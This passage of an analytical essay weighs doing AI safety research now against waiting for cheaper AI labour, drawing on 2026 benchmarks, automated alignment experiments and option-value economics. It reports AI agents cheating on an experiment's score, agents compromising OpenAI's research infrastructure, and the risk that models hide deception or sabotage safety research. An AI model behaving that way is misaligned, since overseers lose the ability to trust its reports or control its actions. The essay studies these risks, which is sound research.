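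These figures are much less impressive than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them at an 80% success rate and finds that METR's benchmark implies task lengths 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. Company work is messier than a benchmark, and automated safety research would be too. But OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months, and Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be further ahead.

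More code or more agent time doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more research. METR (2026) considered what it would mean if researchers produced eight times as much code. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, while other work now slows the researchers down. Or AI might have sped up coding by much less, and the extra code is valuable enough for researchers to spend more of their time on it.

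Choosing the right experiment was expected to be harder for AI than writing code. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from coding. They gave eight open-ended problems in AI research to 20 AI models and 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each participant only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Participants could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip, and the experts could not use AI to help them think.

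Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of speed, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace is not increasing. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified answers, which suits AI.

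Models do worse on tasks that require more judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They are improving at such work as well. METR rated the newest models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

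*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas later published. The agents often chose the same problems as the researchers, but much less often chose the same concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than METR's, because an approach that nobody pursued might still have been good.

### Experiments in automated safety research

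In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents did safety research. The agents looked for ways a weak model can train a stronger one, which stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the stronger model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier research and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, then worked for five more days and scored 0.97.

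The agents worked for 800 hours in total, or 100 eight-hour days, while the two researchers had at most 14 days between them. But the agents cost only about $22 an hour, or $18,000 altogether, so the extra time can reasonably be counted as one of their advantages. A more serious problem is that they cheated on the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder also reports that the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on one of its production models.

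A second experiment, in August, went better in this respect. Anthropic (2026) had Claude agents train small models to do better on public tests of alignment failures, such as deception. The agents' best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and the original model also did better in a separate safety audit that the agents had not trained it to pass. On average, the agents' best ideas beat those of experienced researchers. But even the larger model was tiny compared with a commercial one, and a model that appears less deceptive in two tests may have learned to hide its deception from both.

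Anthropic concluded from the first experiment that automated research is already practical when a computer can score the results, and that designing good evaluations is replacing coming up with ideas as the main difficulty in alignment research. METR's tests suggest that AI systems are still mediocre at designing evaluations.

### Results that are hard to check

An AI company can usually tell whether capabilities research has worked by checking whether the new system scores higher on tests or sells better, and it can try again if the research failed. But waiting to see whether an AI takeover happens isn't a workable way to test a method for preventing one.

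Bowkis and colleagues argue from this that automation could fail even if the AI systems doing the research are trying to help. Much of alignment research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Examples include deciding whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much larger one, or whether ten reassuring results are enough to show that a system is safe. Agents could get such questions wrong and produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments". A developer that believed these assessments would release a dangerous system by mistake.

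Human researchers also make such mistakes, and other people often catch them. Copies of one AI system are less useful for catching each other's mistakes because they are likely to share blind spots. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of serious flaws, only 2.7% of those flaws will get past all three. If three copies of one model each miss 30%, they might all miss the same 30%.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is more hopeful. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which learns from experiments, from conceptual research, which relies on arguments about situations that nobody can test. He thinks people can evaluate empirical research much as they evaluate other experimental sciences. If AI systems can safely do large amounts of it, the results could help people supervise AI work on conceptual questions. For instance, researchers could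 train a model to do well on questions people can check, then study when its honesty and skill carry over to questions they can't.

The evidence from 2026 supports the first half of this plan better than the second. Anthropic's agents made real progress on problems whose solutions could be scored, but METR found that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways.

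### Researchers that people can't yet trust

A misaligned AI that does safety research could sabotage it. The AI might put less effort into methods that would expose it, or leave a subtle flaw in the training of its successor. Using AI to solve alignment therefore seems to require an AI that is already aligned.

Relying on AI systems to do safety research is less circular than it seems, because the first AI researchers only have to be safe enough to do useful work under supervision, not to run the world. People can check some of that work or give the same task to models from different developers. AI control research is meant for this situation. But these precautions work best against obvious sabotage on tasks with clear answers, so tasks without clear answers are a problem here as well.

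The supervision also has to work in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. An agent can do this kind of damage without a secret plan, just by pursuing an ordinary task too recklessly. The incident weakens the case for leaving safety research to agents inside the same companies, though OpenAI did find the problem and tighten its restrictions.

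### Faster research on both sides

In the worked example, the deadline stayed two years away while safety research became 50 times as fast. But the same AI systems can do capabilities research. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, two years' worth of each takes six months, and safety researchers reach the deadline having done no more than they would have without AI. If safety research only doubles in speed because the work needs checking, they reach the deadline having done half as much.

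Capabilities research is already speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR also found that nothing it observed would stop progress from getting faster still, which Mowshowitz highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" safety research will keep pace.

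A shortage of computing power might slow both capabilities and safety research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of speed rules out the view that chips would hold back progress almost immediately, but not the view that they will later. A shortage that slowed capabilities more than safety would make waiting for AI labour more attractive. Theory needs few chips, so it might benefit most, but its results are among the hardest to check.

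AI systems also have to be useful for safety research before they become dangerous. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which systems are capable enough to help a great deal but people can still prevent them from taking over. He argues for using as much of their labour as possible during that period to improve safety, measure risk and strengthen the ability to restrain AI development.

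Nobody knows how long the sweet spot will last. The 2026 experiments suggest it has already begun for research that a computer can score. In the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, the gap between AI that could do nearly all the research and AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything may be only months. The six months of abundant AI labour in the worked example could therefore be optimistic.

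### Which problems can wait

AI labour will be most useful for problems that can wait until the AI exists and whose answers people can check. A safety team might reasonably leave later systems to speed up an interpretability tool or repeat an experiment on a hundred models. It would make less sense to leave those systems to determine whether they themselves can be trusted.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a wider set of problems in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would have to make hard decisions in quick succession. New weapons of mass destruction might appear, a small group might use AI to set up a dictatorship, and people might have to decide what they owe to digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that later AI could help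 with many of these problems, but argue that people can't always leave the work to it.

Some of these problems could arrive before there is AI good enough to solve them. For example, a group could use AI to seize power long before anyone has a trustworthy superhuman adviser, and might control the adviser afterwards. Some opportunities also disappear early. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space while none of them knows which will get there first. Better advice later won't help much if one country has already got there and has no reason to share.

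Of the work these arguments leave for people now, the most valuable may be finding better ways to check AI research. In the worked example, AI systems could produce 25 years' worth of research in the last six months, but people could check only five years' worth. If ten people in a field of 1,000 spent a year on tools that cut checking time from 10% to 8% of the time people would need to do the research themselves, the field could check 6.25 years' worth. That would add 1.25 years of the field's work for 0.01 years of its effort. A team could start by planting errors in AI-written safety papers and measuring what share of them reviewers find.

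Work on institutions also needs to start early, because AI labour can't make a parliament or an international negotiation move 50 times as fast. METR could examine Anthropic's internal data only because Anthropic agreed, and the terms let Anthropic redact METR's findings. A law giving outside evaluators a right to such data would take time to pass, and the evaluators would need time to learn to use it.

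Some studies may become impossible if researchers wait. Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, so researchers who want to study it should start soon. Comparisons such as *TasteVal* will also get harder as fewer researchers are used to working without AI.

### Saving money to buy AI labour

A funder can wait by saving money now and hiring AI systems later. The case for this is stronger than Hanson's argument about investment returns, because the price of research of the same quality may fall much faster than investments grow. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic paid, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours of agent time. If the price of equally good work fell 90% in a year, the same money would buy about 450,000 hours.

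However, the funder might not be able to buy the best AI labour when it matters most. AI companies have stronger systems than the ones they sell, and the chips that run them are also useful for capabilities research. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and some used as much as $23,000. A charity would bid against companies with far more money. It could try to reserve computing power in advance, or persuade a developer to promise a share of its own AI labour to safety research, but either would mean acting before the labour is available.

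More labour also helps little if something else is holding up the research. When people can check only a fifth of what AI systems produce, as in the worked example, doubling the number of AI systems adds nothing. The funder would do better to spend some of the money now on training people to check the work and building tools for them, and save the rest. The case for saving is strongest for work that computers can score, where extra AI systems can make progress without taking more of people's time.

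### Making time for safety near the end

Developers could also give AI systems more time to do the research by slowing AI development once those systems are useful researchers. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would continue smaller-scale research in the meantime. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

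In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that delaying one of Anthropic's training runs by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other companies would keep working during the delay, and so would Anthropic's own researchers. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that work can easily move elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted research on its strongest type of model, the computing power used for those models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

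Even so, a few extra days could be useful if they come when AI systems are doing most of the research. If people can then check research at ten times the rate the field produces it today, three extra days are worth a month of the field's present work. The delay may also have benefits this estimate leaves out, such as making the model harder to steal.

The 14-day rule may matter more if Anthropic repeats it with each model. Its safety researchers could then use the strongest system available before anyone uses it to build a stronger one, which is close to what Carlsmith recommends. But two weeks is very little time to find out whether researchers can trust the system with the work.

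## Is doubt about the effect a reason to wait?

Someone who can't tell whether safety research helps or harms may decide to wait until the answer is clearer. Waiting seems cautious because a project that hasn't started can't hurt anybody. Economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out when this reasoning is sound.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a company wants to flood a valley for a reservoir. On today's estimates the reservoir is worth slightly more than the valley, but within ten years biologists may discover that the valley's plants are valuable. The company can build the reservoir later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that people who ignore the chance to learn more will undervalue leaving the land alone.

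Economists use the term *quasi-option value* for what the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible decision. The OECD credits the economist Henry, among others, for the idea. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an action that can't be undone, and an opportunity to learn.

A safety project can meet all three conditions. Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 8 units of harm, so doing it now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. In two years, evidence will indicate which, with 80% accuracy. A researcher who waits for the evidence and goes ahead only if it is favourable has a 40% chance of doing good and a 10% chance of doing harm, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.2.

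But the deadline may pass before she can act. If there is a probability *p* that she will still be in time, waiting is worth 3.2*p*, which is more than 1 only if *p* is above about 31%. The more accurate the evidence, the lower this threshold:

| How often the evidence is right | Value of waiting if there is still time | Waiting is better if the chance of being in time is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 71% |
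| 80% | 3.2 | 31% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 20% |

Evidence that is right less than about 56% of the time is worth nothing to her. The project would have a positive expected value even if the evidence were unfavourable, so she would go ahead whatever she learned.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that doubt always favours waiting. The option value is never negative, but the overall advantage of waiting can be. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found a similar mistake in another economist's paper. In the example, the evidence adds 2.2 units if it comes in time, but the chance of that is 25%, so waiting is worth only 0.8 and the researcher should start now.

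### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. In dependent learning, the information comes only from development. For example, an oil company that doesn't know whether the seabed off California holds enough oil to be worth extracting can find out only by drilling. The chance to learn is then a reason to do some development rather than wait.

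Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was usually the better description for the wild land they had in mind. A biologist can study a valley's plants without anybody flooding the valley. Safety research fits that description less well, because the activity whose effects are in doubt is itself research.

Some of the facts that determine whether a project helps will become clear even if nobody does the project. Anyone can see whether AI companies hold back systems that seem dangerous, which matters a great deal for research that makes a system look safe enough to release. The pace of AI development and the strictness of regulation will also become clearer with time. But somebody has to build and test a monitoring tool to learn whether it misses dangerous systems, or a training method to learn whether it also makes models more capable.

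One researcher can still wait for other people to run those tests, but if the whole field waits, there will be no results.

If the evidence comes only from doing the work, a small trial is usually better than waiting or going ahead in full. Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions about option value change when people can commit partly. Suppose the researcher can do a tenth of her project now, and this will produce the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time. The trial is worth 0.1, and the other nine-tenths are worth 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88 if there is still time. With a 50% chance of being in time, the plan is worth 0.1 + 1.44 = 1.54, compared with 1 for doing everything now and 0.5 for waiting, which would teach her nothing. If she needed to do half the project to get the evidence, the plan would be worth 1.3.

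Waiting also helps only if it brings good evidence, and the history of RLHF suggests it may not. Christiano and Habryka were still arguing about RLHF's effects after ChatGPT came out, because they couldn't observe what would have happened without the research. A researcher who expects that after a few years she can judge with 80% accuracy whether a project is good may be too optimistic.

### What nobody can undo

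Building is the only irreversible choice in the valley, but in AI safety waiting can be irreversible too. A team can't take back a result once other people have read it, and nobody can go back and do the missing research after people have lost control of AI. Environmental economists have met this problem as well. If pollution may permanently destroy an ecosystem, keeping open the option to preserve it can be a reason to cut pollution before anyone is sure how much the ecosystem is worth.

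Missing the deadline is usually harder to undo than publishing a result. If a paper brings dangerous AI a week closer, safety researchers can make up the lost week with other work. But if a paper persuades a company to release a catastrophic system, nobody can repair the harm. The argument for delay is therefore much stronger for results that might lead to such a release than for results that only save engineers some time.

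The case for waiting is also stronger for publishing than for studying. Unpublished work does little harm, and finishing it early lets the team act sooner once the evidence arrives. Suppose the researcher would have a 25% chance of meeting the deadline if she began work only after the evidence came in, and a 60% chance if the work were already finished. Waiting to begin is worth 3.2 × 0.25 = 0.8, and publishing straight away is worth 1. Doing the work now and waiting to publish is worth 3.2 × 0.6 = 1.92. This assumes that she can keep the result secret and that the work uses no resources, so the real advantage would be smaller.

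A common argument is that people who are unsure about safety research should carry on with it, because starting a research programme takes years of training and hiring, while stopping one takes only a decision. The usual reply is that work becomes very hard to stop once people earn their living from it, especially if only they are qualified to judge whether it is any good.

Suppose the evidence will arrive without the project, and a quarter of the project's good or harm will have happened by then. A researcher who starts now, and stops if the evidence is unfavourable, can expect 2.65 units if the evidence comes before the deadline and 1 if it doesn't. Waiting is then better only if the chance that the evidence comes in time is above about 65%, compared with 31% if the project would never stop. If the project has only an even chance of stopping on unfavourable evidence, the threshold is about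 42%.

Both sides are partly right. A researcher can leave a project, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso left AI safety when he decided that more speculative work was pointless. A field with its own institutes, conferences and degree courses seems less likely to conclude that it does harm and close down. Once a technique is a standard part of building chatbots, as RLHF is, it would stay in use even if all its inventors resigned.

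### Evidence that makes things less clear

Option value depends on information being useful. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower the expected value of a decision for someone with exact probabilities, because they can always do what they would have done without it. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that this guarantee fails for people with imprecise probabilities.

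In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and you can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is 50%, so the bet is worth 1 on average and you should take it.

Now suppose you can find out which urn the coin selected. You know nothing about what is in that urn, so the chance of black could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. You can no longer say whether betting is better than not betting. This is true whichever urn it is, so you know in advance that the information will leave you unable to judge the bet. A person who always picks the option with the least bad worst case would refuse the bet once told, and so would pay almost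 1 unit beforehand not to be told.

Bradley and Steele think rational people should not have to pay to avoid free evidence. They favour what is in effect the maximality rule, which sometimes allows people to do so but never requires it.

A safety researcher could face the same problem. She may be fairly sure that a project would do good on average across all the companies that might lead in AI. If she then learned that the leader will be a company whose behaviour she can't predict at all, she would be less sure what to do, even though she knew more.

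We can't safely assume the answer will be clearer later, particularly if we accept the argument from unknown sign. In the July question session, recorded in *AMA*, a participant asked whether people are getting better at predicting long-term outcomes, and suggested that medical trials and prediction markets had helped. DiGiovanni guessed that people are getting slightly better, but mainly because AI progress reveals something about the forces that will shape the far future.

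DiGiovanni still thought the standard for escaping cluelessness was very high. Even if AI made people much better at forecasting a few years ahead, he saw no reason to expect that skill to carry over to the far future with enough precision. The alternative would be a theory that captured most of what matters about the future in enough detail, but he thought the web of causes it would have to describe was "ludicrously complex". In an August comment under his summary, he said that much more evidence and better models could plausibly let people compare some actions. But those probably won't arrive before the deadline.

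### Waiting has consequences too

Saving money looks like the safest way to wait. In *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a forum discussion of Mogensen's paper, Pablo Stafforini (2019) suggested that altruists who lack good evidence could accumulate resources until they have it. He didn't think saving was subject to the radical uncertainty that affects most attempts to improve the far future, and noted that Hanson and Christiano had made similar points.

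Another participant pointed out that saving gives more power to whoever makes the decisions later. If those people choose badly, the extra money makes their mistake larger. Somebody who is clueless now also needs a reason to think they will be less clueless later. A third warned that a large fortune attracts people with armies and political power. Savings can also disappear, as Bankman-Fried's did.

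DiGiovanni applies his argument to every version of this plan. Building a movement or gaining influence over AI companies can attract the wrong people, much as early warnings about AI did. Quieter ways of preparing, such as saving money or doing research and sharing it selectively, have side effects too. Other donors may copy someone who saves and so fail to fund an urgent project that would have turned out very well. Someone who studies which projects are robust may become attached to one and end up doing something worse than if she had never considered the question.

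He knows these examples sound like nitpicking, but he thinks that is only because people give too much weight to the consequences they intend. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a forum discussion in August 2026, someone asked whether he had ever done anything that he now thinks had better expected total consequences than the alternative. The questioner suggested breathing, or thinking a bit longer about how a plan might backfire, and he answered, "I think no."

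One commenter in that discussion found it very strange that trying to become less clueless could be no better justified than acting at random. Learning helps people in almost every other area of life, and the commenter saw no reason it should stop helping when the aim is to benefit everyone. DiGiovanni could answer that learning helps elsewhere because people find out whether they were right. But the commenter also wants to know why the side effects of learning should be large enough to matter, and the example of the evenings is too slight to explain that.

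The option value calculation can't settle this, because its inputs are open to the same doubt. Suppose the evidence could be right anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time, and the chance of being in time could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Waiting is then worth between 0.2 and about 2.5 units, and acting now is worth 1, so which is better depends on where in those ranges the inputs fall.

A theorem about the limits of a training method is not obviously more likely to backfire than saving money in a billion-dollar fund. Someone who thinks the side effects of saving are too small and speculative to worry about should therefore be willing to say the same about many safety projects. If unknown side effects rule out any verdict on the theorem, they also rule out a verdict on the fund.

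### The Learning Trap

*The Learning Trap* (2026), an essay posted by dan.pandori, uses computer simulations to test what happens to people who respond to doubt by doing nothing. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results and endorsed the argument. The essay was entered in the competition for replies to DiGiovanni, but it isn't among the three prizewinners that Aldred and Tremlett list.

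The first simulation has ten projects and a safe option worth zero. About half of the projects are harmful. At each of 500 steps an agent chooses one option, and if it chooses a project it sees a noisy measurement of that project's value. The essay compares four kinds of agent over 300 runs:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | Has exact probabilities, and takes a project when a value drawn from its current beliefs is better than zero | About 661 |
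| Free choice | Has imprecise probabilities, and chooses at random among options that nothing else clearly beats | About 670 |
| Status quo | Has the same imprecise probabilities, but takes a project only if even its lowest estimate is above zero | 0 |
| Random | Picks any project at random | Near 0 |

The status quo agent never acted. Its estimates for each project initially ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, so no project looked safe, and it never learned anything that could narrow the range because it tried nothing. The free-choice agent began with all 11 options open, had fewer than two left on average by step 100, and ended with one. The difference between its score and the best-guess agent's is too small to mean anything. Both learning agents still finished well ahead of the status quo agent when the projects were harmful on average and the measurements were noisier.

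This demonstrates well that having no verdict is different from having a reason to do nothing. But the status quo agent's rule and starting estimates guarantee that it scores zero, so the simulation wasn't needed to show that. The set-up also makes all learning dependent learning, so an agent that waits can't watch what happens to the others.

It also keeps mistakes small, since a bad choice usually loses only a unit or two and the agent has hundreds of steps in which to recover. Suppose instead there was a 1% chance that one of the ten projects would do 100,000 units of permanent damage. An agent that tried them all would have an expected loss of 1,000 units, more than the 670 it could hope to gain.

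The second simulation removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions whose values are equal and opposite, has no evidence about which is the good one, and never finds out. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess gained an average of 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002, and tossing a coin did no better. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about decisions like this. But the program draws each guess independently of the truth, so the guesses couldn't have done better than chance. People who defend best guesses, such as Gregory Lewis, think their guesses are slightly better than chance.

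The third model is the essay's main argument. An agent can stay in a familiar field that yields 1 unit per step, or try an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar field is good, it yields 2 units per step. If it is bad, trying it does 50 units of harm, and the agent returns permanently to the familiar field. With *T* steps in total, trying the unfamiliar field is better if the chance that it is good is above 51/(*T* + 51). This threshold is 84% for 10 steps, 34% for 100 and 9% for 500.

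An agent with 500 steps can decide without an exact probability. If the chance could be anything from 15% to 90%, trying the new field is better at every value in that range, so it is better even by DiGiovanni's standard. The essay concludes that people may be able to compare long-term policies, such as exploring and then adapting, even when they can't compare single actions.

DiGiovanni made three objections in the comments. He has never recommended doing nothing by default, because people can still decide on other grounds when consequences don't settle what to do. He also thought the argument requires people to become aware of all the considerations that determine whether an action is good, which is much harder than becoming aware of some new ones. And he was willing to grant that exploring is better for some value of *T*, but said nobody knows *T*. In reply, dan.pandori accepted that the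 sequence doesn't recommend inaction, and attributed the rest to a disagreement about how clueless people are and how hard it is to become less so.

The last objection matters most for AI safety, where *T* is the time left before the deadline. In the model, exploring is a better choice when there is plenty of time, but some forecasters expect very little. The case for exploring also depends on the harm being limited. If the harm were 5,000 units instead of 50, an agent with 500 steps would need a 91% chance that the new field was good to justify exploring it.

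But the model also makes waiting look better than it should. Its familiar field yields 1 unit per step for as long as the agent stays there, whereas researchers don't stop AI companies from building more powerful systems by staying out of AI safety. If staying in the field also carried a chance of losing everything, and exploring reduced that chance, exploring could be worthwhile even with little time left.
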